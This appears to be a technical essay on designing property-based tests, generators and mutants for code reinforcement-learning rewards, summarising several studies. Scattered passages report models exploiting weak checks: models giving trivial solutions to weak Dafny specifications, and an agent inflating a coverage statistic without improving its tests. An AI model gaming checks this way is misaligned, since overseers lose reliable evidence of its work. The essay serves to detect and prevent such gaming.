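A generator can also satisfy a strict precondition without discarding any inputs. In one of their examples, a JAX function averages values over groups of devices and requires every device to be in exactly one group. A random list of lists almost never meets that condition, so the agent's generator draws a group label for each device and puts devices with the same label together, which makes every draw valid.

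Good input ranges don't help if the test never makes the call that exposes the bug. Only two of the 365 bugs in PBT-Bench were missed by every combination of original model and prompt in at least two of three runs. One appears when a program updates a two-way dictionary with another two-way dictionary. About 70% of default inputs trigger it once a test makes that call, but agents rarely made it. The other requires a configuration file that splits one table into three or more sections with other tables in between, and the obstacle was finding such a file by search.

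### Inputs that the specification forbids

A generator can also draw too widely, and then correct programs lose reward. Vikram and colleagues give an example that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for Python's `timedelta`, which represents a length of time. The test drew days, hours and five other quantities with no upper limit. Python raises an `OverflowError` when a `timedelta` gets too long, so the constructor crashed although nothing was wrong with it. Cut down to two quantities, the fault and its repair look like this:

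```python
# Before: no upper limits
@given(days=st.integers(min_value=0), hours=st.integers(min_value=0))

# After: limits from the specification, here about a century
@given(days=st.integers(0, 36_500), hours=st.integers(0, 23))
```

Suppose the task is to convert such a duration to seconds. One candidate builds a `timedelta` and another multiplies plain integers. Both are correct for every duration up to a century. With the first generator, the `timedelta` candidate crashes and scores 0 while the other scores 1, so training would discourage the model from using the standard library for no good reason.

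A tempting repair is to catch the error and carry on. GPT-4 did this in another test from the same study, which drew year, month and day separately and so produced dates like 31 February. Reduced to its core:

```python
# Before: an error counts as a pass
@given(st.integers(1, 9999), st.integers(1, 12), st.integers(1, 31))
def test_week(y, m, d):
    try:
        assert 1 <= iso_week(date(y, m, d)) <= 53
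    except ValueError:
        pass

# After: draws real dates only
@given(st.dates())
def test_week(day):
    assert 1 <= iso_week(day) <= 53
```

The `except` line hides the impossible dates, but also any `ValueError` from the program being tested. A candidate that raises one on every date would pass. Opus 5 left a similar gap in the PostgreSQL test, which discards any query that the server rejects. As Naziri and colleagues point out, the test can't detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query. That may be tolerable when testing a mature database, but in a reward it encourages the model to write programs that refuse difficult inputs. The decision to discard an input should therefore depend only on the input itself.

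The other easy way to avoid invalid inputs is to generate only simple ones. In *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026), a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote generators for seven Java programs, including compilers and file parsers, and refined them after trial runs. On four of the seven, its generators reached significantly more code branches than generators written by people. But in three of five attempts at a JavaScript compiler, one version of the agent made its generator worse while refining it. After seeing that its inputs never reached the branches that control the most code, it switched to shorter, plainer programs so that more of them would compile. The inputs became less varied and reached less of the code.

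Another failure had the opposite cause. For a parser of Java class files, the agent assembled the files byte by byte, and the parser rejected many of them early. The human-written generator used the library's own tools for building class files and reached about twice as many branches as the agent's. A prompt can point the model to such tools when they exist. The simplest version of the agent cost $7.54 per generator, which is affordable for one library but expensive when repeated for several thousand training problems, though generators for small programming tasks should need far less work.

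Vikram also tried steering the inputs towards unexplored code during the run. This raised coverage by 40% on average with the human-written generators but made no significant difference with the agent's. Not needing to steer the agent's generators is convenient for a reward, because plain random draws take less compute and don't depend on the candidate's code.

### Checking a generator before use

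Valid inputs and varied inputs need separate checks, as the JavaScript case shows. To check validity, the tester can write the precondition as its own function and run it on a large sample. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a Rust testing library that automatically draws 10,000 inputs from each generator and checks each one against a validity function. The library also computes statistics that the user chooses, such as how many web addresses contain a query. If the same model writes the generator and the validity function, it can misread the task the same way in both, so it is worth having a person, or a model in a separate request, write the validity function from the specification.

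The number of draws the test discards is the next thing to check, and Hypothesis can print it. In an example from its documentation, a test that keeps only even integers has 100 passing examples and 12 invalid ones. Hypothesis also raises a health check when a test filters out too much. A high number of discards usually means that the generator should build valid inputs directly. Where some filtering is unavoidable, the Hypothesis manual recommends attaching `.filter()` to the generator and keeping `assume()` for more complicated conditions.

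A low discard count doesn't show that the generator is sound, because the few discarded inputs may be important ones. The line `assume(q not in xs)` discards every case where the query is in the list, but random queries seldom match, so very few draws are lost and no warning appears. Naziri and colleagues recommend that a model writing tests record the inputs it excludes. A reviewer can then compare that record with the specification.

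Printing 20 or 30 inputs takes little time and shows gross faults, such as lists that are never empty or text that is always plain English letters. For rarer cases it is better to count. Hypothesis has a function called `event()` that labels a draw and reports how often each label occurred:

```python
event("query in list" if q in xs else "query not in list")
```

A run of 200 draws misses a case less than 1% of the time if the case makes up at least 2.3% of the draws. That figure can serve as the minimum share for each boundary the specification mentions. Vikram's agent received similar counts for branches inside the program. In a compiler for a small version of Python, only 24 of the 822 inputs that reached the check on `+` joined two lists with different element types, and from that count the agent could tell what to generate more often.

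Counts like these become less reliable once a model is optimising for them. Keles found that an agent told to improve a statistic may raise it without improving the tests, and calls preventing this an open problem. One precaution is to hide some boundary cases from the model that writes the generator and count those as well.

The last step is to fix the number of random draws and the seed that determines their values. Suppose a GRPO group contains eight copies of a program that fails on one draw in a thousand, and each copy is tested on its own 200 draws. The chance that some copies fail while others pass is about 80%, and training would then favour some copies over identical ones by luck. In PBT-Bench, the same test of a finite-field library found the bug with some seeds and missed it with others, because few of the polynomials it drew had the three kinds of factor needed to trigger it.

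Running all the candidates in a group on one stored list of inputs removes that noise. Drawing a new list at the next training step keeps the model from memorising the inputs. Hypothesis also saves failing inputs and replays them in later runs, which would give candidates scored later a harder test. Anyone who uses its runner directly can prevent this with `database=None`. Hypothesis's time limit for a single draw can also fail a correct program on a busy machine. Jing and colleagues disabled the limit with `deadline=None` and allowed each test function 30 seconds in total.

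## Checking that correct programs pass

Many mistakes in a test only show up when it runs, so each test needs a trial on a program that is known to be correct. If there is a reference solution, the trial takes a few lines:

```python
from collections import Counter

outcomes = Counter()
for x in inputs:                  # 1,000 or more draws from the generator
    try:
        check(reference, x)       # runs the program and asserts one property
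        outcomes["passed"] += 1
    except AssertionError:
        outcomes["failed check"] += 1
    except Exception:
        outcomes["crashed"] += 1
```

A crash makes the test invalid, and a failed check means that the property is probably unsound. The loop continues after the first failure because the counts help with the repair. If every draw crashes, the test most likely calls the program wrongly. If only a few do, the generator is probably drawing forbidden inputs. A check that fails on nearly every draw usually states the wrong rule, while one that fails on a handful has often left out an exception. (Occasionally the reference solution is at fault.)

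Using many draws is worthwhile because an error that this screen misses affects every candidate scored afterwards. A property that is false on one input in a thousand has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent draws. It would then reject about 10% of correct programs tested on 100 draws each. With 5,000 draws, its chance of passing is less than 1%, and the screen only has to run once per test.

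### What the screen found in GPT-4's tests

Vikram and colleagues ran this kind of screen on tests from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their results are a historical baseline. They chose 40 deterministic functions from ten Python libraries and treated the libraries as correct. For each function, they gave each model the single-stage prompt five times and the two-stage prompt five times. The 1,200 responses contained 3,110 test functions, and they ran each one 1,000 times.

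| Model and prompt | Test functions | Valid | Valid and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two-stage | 733 | 400 | 306 (41.74%) |
| Claude 3 Opus, two-stage | 931 | 423 | 289 (31.04%) |
| GPT-4, single-stage | 212 | 97 | 54 (25.47%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, two-stage | 799 | 209 | 124 (15.51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, single-stage | 220 | 39 | 25 (11.36%) |
| Claude 3 Opus, single-stage | 215 | 53 | 16 (7.44%) |
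| All | 3,110 | 1,221 (39.26%) | 814 (26.17%) |

The study's headline figure of one usable test per 2.4 samples is the reciprocal of 41.74%. A "sample" must mean a test function, since a two-stage response from GPT-4 contained between three and four test functions. The figure is also an average, and tests for `networkx` and `pandas` passed much less often than tests for `zlib`.

Crashes accounted for most of the losses. Of the 1,221 functions that ran cleanly, a third failed a check. To find out whether false properties caused those failures, raters read the documentation and labelled the first five assertions in half of the valid samples. They judged 173 of 219 assertions (79%) sound. Two raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

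The screen flagged no test whose assertions the raters considered sound, and it missed only one unsound test. The reported recall of 97.14% implies that there were 35 unsound tests in total. The missed test contained a false assertion that fails only on an edge case, and 1,000 runs never produced that case.

Whether testing exposes a false property can depend on which inputs the generator draws. For example, Gemini wrote a property requiring the output of numpy's `cumsum` to have the same shape as the input. This is false because `cumsum` flattens its input unless the caller specifies an axis, so `[[0]]`, with shape (1, 1), gives an output with shape (1,). Testing exposes the error almost immediately if the generator draws two-dimensional arrays, but never if it draws only one-dimensional arrays.

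GPT-4's test for `find_cycle` in networkx asserted that a graph without a cycle has fewer edges than nodes. This property isn't in the documentation, and it holds only for undirected graphs. A directed graph with edges from 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3 has three nodes, three edges and no cycle. The generator could produce directed graphs, but a correct program fails the test only on those with no cycle and at least as many edges as nodes.

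The third error is the easiest to miss. Python's `isocalendar` converts a date to a year, week and weekday under the ISO standard, where week 1 is the week that contains the year's first Thursday. GPT-4 asserted that the ISO year is either the ordinary year or, in week 1, the year after. This allows for dates in late December that fall in the next ISO year, but not for dates in early January that fall in the previous one. For example, 1 January 2021 was a Friday, so it belongs to week 53 of 2020. Only about one date in 425 violates the assertion. If dates were drawn independently and uniformly, 100 runs would catch the error about 21% of the time and 1,000 runs about 90%. Hypothesis would probably do better, since it generates small values such as month 1 and day 1 more often.

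Vikram and colleagues often saw assertions that held for most inputs but failed on edge cases. But plainly false properties must have been common too. GPT-4's 400 valid two-stage tests passed on 87% of runs on average, and 306 of them never failed, so the other 94 must have averaged a pass rate of a little under half.

### Why a bug hunt gives a different rate

The 2025 evaluation of Agentic-PBT measured how many of an agent's bug reports were valid, which is different from what the numbers above measure, though people often compare them. Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it filed 984 bug reports. Claude then scored the reports, and the researchers drew 50 at random from the top-scoring 80%. Two of the researchers judged each report separately and settled their differences by discussion. They found that 56% described real bugs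 (95% interval 42% to 70%) and that 32% were both real and worth reporting to the maintainers.

Before the discussion, the two reviewers agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.31. The sample also left out the lowest-scoring fifth of reports. If none of those described real bugs, about 45% of all 984 reports would.

Maaz and colleagues used what they learned to write a stricter scoring guide. Claude gave 21 reports full marks, and 18 of them were real bugs. Ranking by a model seems to help, but with only 21 reports, the true share of real bugs among such reports could be anywhere from about 65% to 95%.

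None of this shows what share of the agent's properties were sound, because a sound property that passed on the library never led to a report and so isn't counted in the 56%. The older study counted that result as a success. A property that exposes a real bug leads to a valid report in the agent study but counts as "unsound" in the older one.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tests, of which 970 pass, 10 expose real bugs and 20 fail because their properties are false. Only a third of the failures come from real bugs, even though just 2% of all the tests are known to be wrong.

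Naziri and colleagues also warn against comparing the two original results. Their later experiment allows a rough estimate of the more useful rate, false failures per test. With Claude Opus 5, the agent's tests produced 627 distinct failures and the two-stage prompt's tests produced 1,298. In a sample of 30 failures from each, 9 of the agent's and 4 of the two-stage prompt's were real faults. This suggests about 19 false failures per hundred tests for the agent and 16 for the two-stage prompt.

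Both rates are rough, and the share of tests affected should be lower than either because one test can fail in several ways. That looks much better than GPT-4's best result, where 58% of test functions failed the screen. However, the programs were different, and Naziri and colleagues counted only tests that could run.

### Whole sets of properties

A strict reward needs every property for a task to be sound. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measured this for five models from 2025. Their benchmark has 420 methods, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects. The model writes a set of postconditions for each method, in an existing contract language for Python or Java. The benchmark attaches the set to the original code and runs the project's own tests, which reach about 99% of the method's lines on average. A set is correct only if every test finishes and no postcondition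 fails. (A separate score, based on broken versions of each method, measures strength.)

| Model | Description only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.3% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0% | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.2% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

A set fails if any one of its postconditions fails, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 79% of assertions that Vikram's raters found sound. If every set had five postconditions and errors were independent, a 65% success rate would mean that about 92% of individual postconditions were correct. Showing the model the code helped, but the code here was correct, so a postcondition that merely describes one of its implementation choices also passes.

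Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude. In 54% of them, the model had misused the contract language. One Java operator recalls a variable's value from before the method ran, and a typical mistake was to apply it to a variable that did not exist then. When the prompt included a short guide to the contract language, GPT-5's success rate rose from 52% to 77%. Claude's rose to 81% from either 63% or 65%, since two tables in the paper give different starting figures. A prompt for Hypothesis tests could include a similar guide, although models may already know that library better.

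Another 34% of the incorrect sets contained a hallucinated property. One method's description said that it removed repeated and trailing underscores, and Claude asserted that the result never *starts* with an underscore. Another description said that a method "doesn't handle signed values". Claude asserted that the result is never negative, but the method only gives the sign bit no special treatment. If the sample is representative, about 15% of all the sets from these two models failed because of a hallucinated property.

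The true rate may be higher, because the projects' tests use a few dozen fixed cases per method. A rule like GPT-4's claim about the ISO year would pass unless one of those cases fell in early January. Someone building a reward can run the same postconditions on thousands of generated inputs.

### Using an accepted solution as a gate

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a much worse figure: 65 of 105 tests written by a model (61.9%) failed on the accepted solution. These were not property-based tests. They were added to tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, each with an accepted fix and tests to check other fixes. Rajan identified 11 tasks whose tests needed strengthening, mostly because wrong fixes could pass them, and the model wrote each extra test to reject a particular wrong fix.

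The gate added each new test to the project's test file, applied the accepted fix and ran only that test. In 111 checks, the test failed 65 times, passed 40 times and gave no clear result 6 times.

Rajan describes six bad tests from an earlier run. Two could not run properly because one used the wrong import style and the other passed the same argument twice. The other four had wrong expectations or a wrong setup. For example, one expected Django's `escape()` function, which encodes HTML, to decode it. The 61.9% therefore includes both invalid tests and wrong expected results, and it comes from large codebases and unusually demanding requests. It is a good reason to run the gate, but it is poor evidence of how often models write false properties.

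Before adding the gate, Rajan had a model read each test instead of running it. The model judged whether the test would reject the wrong fix, with a majority vote over three samples. This judge approved all six of the bad tests. Going by its verdicts, 10 of the 11 tasks were repaired, but when Rajan applied the gate to the same tests, only 3 still counted as repaired. Letting the test-writing model try again after a rejection raised the total to 9, and a plain request for more tests worked as well as a carefully worded one.

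A property that holds for one accepted solution can fail for other correct programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which generates example tests for programming contests, reduces this risk by collecting up to eight human-written solutions per problem. It accepts the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. When a problem allows different correct outputs, a model writes a function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent. Properties can be checked in the same way, by requiring each one to hold for all the collected solutions.

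If a test fails on some of the correct solutions, someone has to decide how many failures to tolerate. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) removes the generated tests that fail the most known-correct solutions, but one filter can drop at most 25% of a problem's generated tests, and a later one at most 30% of the rest. These limits keep a few bad solutions from causing the removal of too many useful tests. With an all-or-nothing reward, however, any bad test that stays because the limit has been reached can give a correct program 0, so discarding the whole problem would be safer.

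Running the reference solution also misses some invalid inputs, because a program may print an answer even when none exists. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) gives an example from a task that asks for whole-number lengths. For some generated inputs no such lengths existed, but the input checker accepted them and the reference solution printed numbers anyway. The resulting tests rejected correct programs written by Qwen3-32B. Comparing several correct solutions would help here too, since they may well disagree on an impossible input. Checking the output against a strong enough property would also help, because no output could satisfy it on such an input and even the reference would fail.

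### When there is no correct program

Many new tasks come without a reference solution, and then there are only partial substitutes.

The easiest check uses the worked examples in the task statement. A property $P$ has to accept every published pair of input $x$ and correct output $y$, and checking $P(x, y)$ doesn't require a program. A failure almost certainly means the property is wrong, but most statements have only a few examples, and those tend to be ordinary cases. Three sample dates would almost certainly not expose GPT-4's error about the ISO year. The pairs also can't test the generator, and they can't test a metamorphic relation unless two of them happen to be related in the way it requires.

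*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which a specification must accept all the correct examples and reject a set of wrong ones. Those that pass are still only "candidate specifications", because nobody has shown that they hold for other inputs.

Another substitute is agreement among candidate programs. In the version that Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, developed for ordinary unit tests, a model first writes test outlines without expected outputs. It then completes each outline several times, and the most common completion wins. Separately, the model writes candidate programs and revises them by answering questions about their possible flaws. Every program runs on every test, and programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group with the score

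$$\text{score} = (\text{tests passed}) \times \sqrt{\text{programs in the group}}$$

The method uses a program from the group with the highest score as the reference and discards any test that this program fails. Taherkhani and colleagues report that their full method raised the share of correct tests by up to 39%. Before that, only 35% to 51% of the tests were correct for one model.

The formula can also favor a mistake that many programs share. Suppose six programs misread the task in the same way and pass five of eight tests, while two correct programs pass six. The first group scores 12.2 and the second 8.5, so the first becomes the reference. The correct programs would score only 11.3 even if they passed all eight tests. With the wrong reference, the filter would discard the tests that reveal the mistake. This is a serious weakness in a reward, because the tasks worth training on are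 often those the model usually gets wrong.

Forbidden inputs can also make correct programs appear to disagree. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) describes a task that requires $n \ge 0$, where three correct solutions may each handle a negative number differently and so look unreliable. The proposed remedy is to drop test inputs that crash many programs or produce widely varying outputs. A hard but valid edge case can have the same effects, so it is better to check each input against the precondition first and count votes only on inputs that pass.

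A second model, ideally from another developer, can write its own properties from the same specification. Properties that both models write are probably safer than those from only one. Zhang and Zhai show five different ways to write the rule that a list is in order, so running both models' checks on the same input-output pairs is more reliable than comparing their text. Keeping only shared properties discards good ones that only one model wrote, and it misses any error that both models make because a sentence in the specification is ambiguous. None of these studies measured how often two models invent the same false property.

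Asking the second model to review the first one's properties can also fail, because the reviewer may be too lenient or too strict. Rajan's judge approved tests that could not pass. When Naziri and colleagues had two models trace tests to their sources, the models disagreed in 25 cases, and in 15 of those the second model found no source at all. One of the researchers settled all 25 and sided with the first model in 21. A rule that kept only the properties the second model could trace to a source would therefore have discarded some well-founded ones.

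Human review is the remaining option, and its reliability depends on what reviewers are asked. Vikram's raters, who only had to decide whether the documentation supported an assertion, agreed with a kappa of 0.86. Kappa was 0.69 for the researchers who judged Naziri's sampled failures, and 0.31 for the reviewers of the Agentic-PBT reports, who also had to guess what developers intended. Reviewers of properties should therefore see the specification and be asked which sentence implies the property.

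Sometimes the specification doesn't settle whether a property is correct. For example, Agentic-PBT reported that the `easter()` function in python-dateutil returned dates that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using a different calendar. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that only a library's maintainers can decide the correct property when the code relies on an unstated assumption. For a training task, the equivalent is to ask whoever wrote the task, or to drop the property.

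That team's full review process would be far too slow for thousands of training problems. Three experts examined each high-priority bug, taking an hour on average, and discarded it if any one of them had doubts. Reviewing a random sample is more practical and gives an estimate of how many false properties are left. If a reviewer checks 100 properties and finds no false ones, the true rate is probably below 3%, with 95% confidence. Even at 3%, if each task had five properties, about one task in seven would have at least one false property.

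## Checking that wrong programs fail

A test can be valid and sound and still be vacuous. Here is one for the sorting function:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), unique=True))
def test_my_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert isinstance(ys, list)              # true of most wrong programs too
    if len(set(xs)) < len(xs):               # never true: unique=True rules out repeats
        assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
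    try:
        assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    except Exception:                        # also catches the failed assertion
        pass
    assert my_sort(xs) == ys                 # compares the program with itself
```

A correct sort passes on every randomly drawn input, so a trial run on the reference solution reveals no problem. But any function that returns a list and gives the same answer twice also passes, including one that always returns an empty list.

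Type and range checks are true of correct programs but rule out few wrong ones. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that proves whether a program meets its specification. The task is to count the rungs that someone must add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The specification, labelled strong in the benchmark that supplied the task, only requires a result of at least zero. A program that always returns 0 therefore meets it, even for a ladder that needs 462 new rungs.

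The check for repeated elements never runs, because the generator never produces any. Counting how often each assertion runs reveals this, for example by calling Hypothesis's `event()` inside the branch. The `try` block suppresses the failure of the assertion inside it, because a failed assertion in Python raises an `Exception`.

The last line compares the program with itself, and longer versions of this mistake are hard to spot. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes one in a test for an air traffic control simulator. The test checks that an aircraft circling a fixed point flies a loop within 6% of the expected width, which it calculates by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function with the aircraft's actual speed. A fault that lowers the speed from 230 to 200 knots shrinks the loop by 24%, but the expected width shrinks with it and the test passes. When Canedo took the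 expected value from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of that module's 46 mutants. This result comes from one system by one author, but a property used in a reward shouldn't get its expected value from the candidate's own helper functions.

Coverage doesn't reveal this mistake, because every line runs and the faulty value reaches the assertion. Running a test on wrong programs is the reliable way to find out whether it rejects them, but few researchers do this. Of the 83 studies of model-written tests that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 38 reported weak or missing assertions and 11 reported assertions that were too strict, but only 13 injected faults to see whether the checks would catch them.

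### Three properties and four programs

For sorting, the exercise is small enough to do by hand.

| Program | Ordered | Same length | Same elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns an empty list | passes | caught | caught |
| returns *n* zeros for *n* elements | passes | passes | caught |
| sorts but drops duplicates | passes | caught only if the generator draws duplicates | caught only if the generator draws duplicates |
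| correct sort | passes | passes | passes |

The ordering check catches none of the three wrong programs in the table. But the table doesn't include a program that returns its input unchanged, and without the ordering check the test would pass that program. A property can therefore look useless just because the wrong programs are badly chosen. The length check catches two of the programs, but it adds nothing to a test that already compares elements.

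Whether the test catches the third program depends on the generator. Suppose each list contains five integers, drawn independently and uniformly. If the integers lie between -100 and 100, about 5% of the lists contain a duplicate, and 100 lists expose the program 99% of the time. If the range contains a billion integers, 100 lists expose it about once in a million runs. Hypothesis does better than that because it draws small values more often, but a generator that deliberately produces duplicates is safer.

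### Property mutants

Picking wrong programs by hand takes too long for thousands of tasks, so Vikram and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. Ordinary mutation testing makes small changes to a program's source code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. A property mutant instead calls the correct function and alters what it returns:

$$f'(x) = mut(f(x))$$

For the "same elements" property, a mutant could remove duplicates from a correctly sorted list:

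```python
def mutant(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)                  # correct so far
    return list(dict.fromkeys(ys))    # drops duplicates, keeps the order
```

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads the documentation and lists properties of the function.
2. For each property, it writes mutants whose output breaks that property.
3. A script takes a test that is already known to be valid and sound, and replaces its call to the real function with a call to a mutant.
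4. The script runs the test. If an assertion fails, the test has "killed" the mutant. A crash doesn't count.

The formal definition requires a mutant to break its property on every input. The mutant above breaks its property only on lists with duplicates, and one that reverses the output does so only on lists with at least two different elements. Killing such mutants therefore requires a generator that produces these lists as well as the right assertion.

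Vikram and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{property mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants run}}$$

$$\text{property coverage} = \frac{\text{properties with at least one mutant killed}}{\text{all listed properties}}$$

They applied both to the tests from their three models, with five listed properties for each of the 40 library functions.

| Model and prompt | Mutants run | Mutation score | Property coverage |
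|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single-stage | 89 | 79.78% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, two-stage | 244 | 62.70% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus, two-stage | 258 | 59.69% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus, single-stage | 293 | 58.02% | 9% |
| GPT-4, two-stage | 480 | 51.88% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, single-stage | 140 | 43.57% | 5.5% |

GPT-4 with the single-stage prompt had the highest mutation score, killing 71 of 89 mutants, but almost the lowest coverage, at 14 of 200 properties. The score includes only valid and sound tests, and that prompt produced just 54 such test functions. Coverage includes every property, so a property whose tests all crashed counts as missed. The two-stage prompt produced 306 such functions, which killed 249 of 480 mutants and covered 41 properties.

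The two-stage prompt's lower score probably also has a harmless cause. Each of its functions checks only one property, whereas a single-stage function checks several, so it will often miss a mutant that breaks a different property. For a reward, coverage is a better guide than this score, because a wrong program can still be rewarded if it breaks only properties that the tests leave out.

*XREPOTEST* (2026) tested 14 models on Go, Rust and Ruby code and reports consistently higher mutation scores when only passing tests count. Getting more tests to run doesn't necessarily make them stronger. In *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), every property ran in 47.82% of GPT-4o's outputs when two examples were added to the prompt, up from 41.66% without them, but the mutation score didn't improve.

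Coverage also depends on the list of properties, which GPT-4 wrote too. One of GPT-4's mutants reverses the output of numpy's cumulative sum to violate the property that the output never decreases, but this property doesn't hold when the input contains negative numbers. A sound test can't assert it, though it could still catch the reversed output another way, such as by checking the last element.

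### What newer models leave out

Zhang and Zhai used a stricter measure to evaluate models from 2025. They call a set of postconditions complete if it accepts the original method and rejects all of its mutants. Each method has about 24 mutants, all of which fail the project's own tests. Fixed rules produced some of them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the others.

| Model | Correct | Complete | Complete, from the description only |
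|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 2.6% |

The first two columns average over prompts with the description, the code or both. Claude wrote more correct sets than GPT-5 but fewer complete ones. A third of Claude's correct sets killed every mutant, compared with just over half of GPT-5's. With five attempts per method, the chance of at least one complete set rose to 44.6% for GPT-5 and 29.2% for Claude. The short guide to the contract language raised Claude's correctness to 81% but its completeness only to 28.3%.

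Rates on ordinary code are probably even lower, because Zhang and Zhai dropped 111 of the 531 methods they sampled. They dropped about half of these because the contract languages couldn't handle them, and the rest because even experts would struggle to write a complete set of contracts for them.

In 78% of 50 inspected cases where a mutant survived a correct set of postconditions from GPT-5 or Claude, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely. For a function that computes the distance between two vectors, Claude's postconditions required a non-negative decimal number that is zero exactly when the vectors are equal. A mutant that started the sum of squares at one instead of zero survived. GPT-5's complete set compared the result with the distance formula.

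In another 16% of the cases, the postcondition missed a change to an object's stored data. In the remaining 6%, it crashed on the mutant's output, for instance by reading an attribute of `None`. A reward should count such a crash as a failure by the candidate, provided the same check runs without crashing on the reference solution's output.

When Claude saw only the code, 38.8% of its sets for methods under 20 lines were complete, compared with 7.6% for methods of 40 lines or more. Short, self-contained problems, which are common in training data, should therefore be easier than these averages suggest.

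*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested 24 somewhat older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 40 problems of that kind. Each model read a description with a few examples and wrote a Python function that accepts or rejects an output. The benchmark compares this function with a reference postcondition on many input-output pairs, some of them deliberately wrong.

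These pairs separate postconditions that are too strict from ones that are too weak. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. A postcondition that also requires the result to be non-negative rejects the correct output -2 for [-5, -2, -10]. One that only checks that no element exceeds the result accepts the wrong output 20 for [5, 2, 10].

The median share of wrong outputs accepted per task fell from 5% for Claude 3 Haiku to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on some tasks, even the best models accepted more than a quarter of the wrong outputs or rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones. No model solved the task of finding the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 came close but also counted repeated digits.

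The choice of wrong outputs mattered too. Prasetya and colleagues checked postconditions written by Claude 3.7 against hand-written tests that reached every branch of the reference programs. Of the postconditions that passed, 9.6% failed when they added automatically generated input-output pairs, including outputs from mutated programs.

A formal proof doesn't solve the problem of weak properties, because it only shows that a program meets the specification as written. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had models write programs with machine-checked proofs. They inspected a random sample of the successes and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from other languages or from prose. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models sometimes gave a trivial solution with a correct proof.

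Silva and colleagues apply a stricter standard. If $A(x)$ is the set of outputs that a specification allows for input $x$, the specification is strong when

$$|A(x)| = 1 \quad \text{for every valid } x$$

One tool proves that a specification is weak by finding a second program that also meets it and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Of 3,910 verified methods, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. In one benchmark, 70.2% of the single-method specifications labelled strong were weak. But this definition of weakness is too strict for tasks with several right answers, such as finding a shortest route when several tie.

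### A practical screen

The cheapest screen uses programs that make no attempt at the task. For sorting, a few lines are enough:

```python
trivial = [
    lambda xs: None,
    lambda xs: [],
    lambda xs: [0] * len(xs),
    lambda xs: xs,         # returns the input unchanged
    lambda xs: 1 / 0,      # always crashes
]
```

Checking that wrong programs fail takes seconds and needs no reference solution. For a yes-or-no task, the wrong programs should include one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. A program that returns the correct answers for the examples in the task statement and a constant for everything else is also useful. If any of these programs passes, the tests are too weak to use as a reward.

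Mutants, which are copies of a correct solution with small changes, check whether tests can make finer distinctions. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), the rule-based tool mutmut makes around 18 mutants per task on HumanEval and 9 on MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. Language models can also write mutants, but many of those they wrote without access to the existing tests were trivial faults that the tests already caught. Showing the models the tests produced harder mutants.

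Using both rule-based and model-written mutants is best, because leaving out either kind makes tests look stronger than they are. Claude's measured completeness rose from 20.7% to 29.4% when Zhang and Zhai left out the model-written mutants, and to 22.9% when they left out the rule-based ones. Using too few mutants has the same effect. GPT-5's measured completeness was 33.1% with a random tenth of the mutants, 26.2% with 80% of them, and 25.5% with all of them.

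If there are correct input-output pairs but no reference solution, a model can propose wrong outputs directly. *SpecRL* (2026) prompts the model for plausible errors, such as values that are off by one, and scores a specification by the share of these outputs it rejects. The worked examples in a task statement could supply pairs for the same check, but not for properties that compare two runs.

Mutants are still guesses about how programs go wrong. A reward has to judge programs from the model being trained, so that model's own wrong answers are the most relevant test. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes a way to collect such programs. It samples many solutions to each task, finds the faulty ones by comparing outputs on generated inputs, and ranks them by difficulty:

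$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \frac{\text{tests that trigger the fault}}{\text{all tests}}$$

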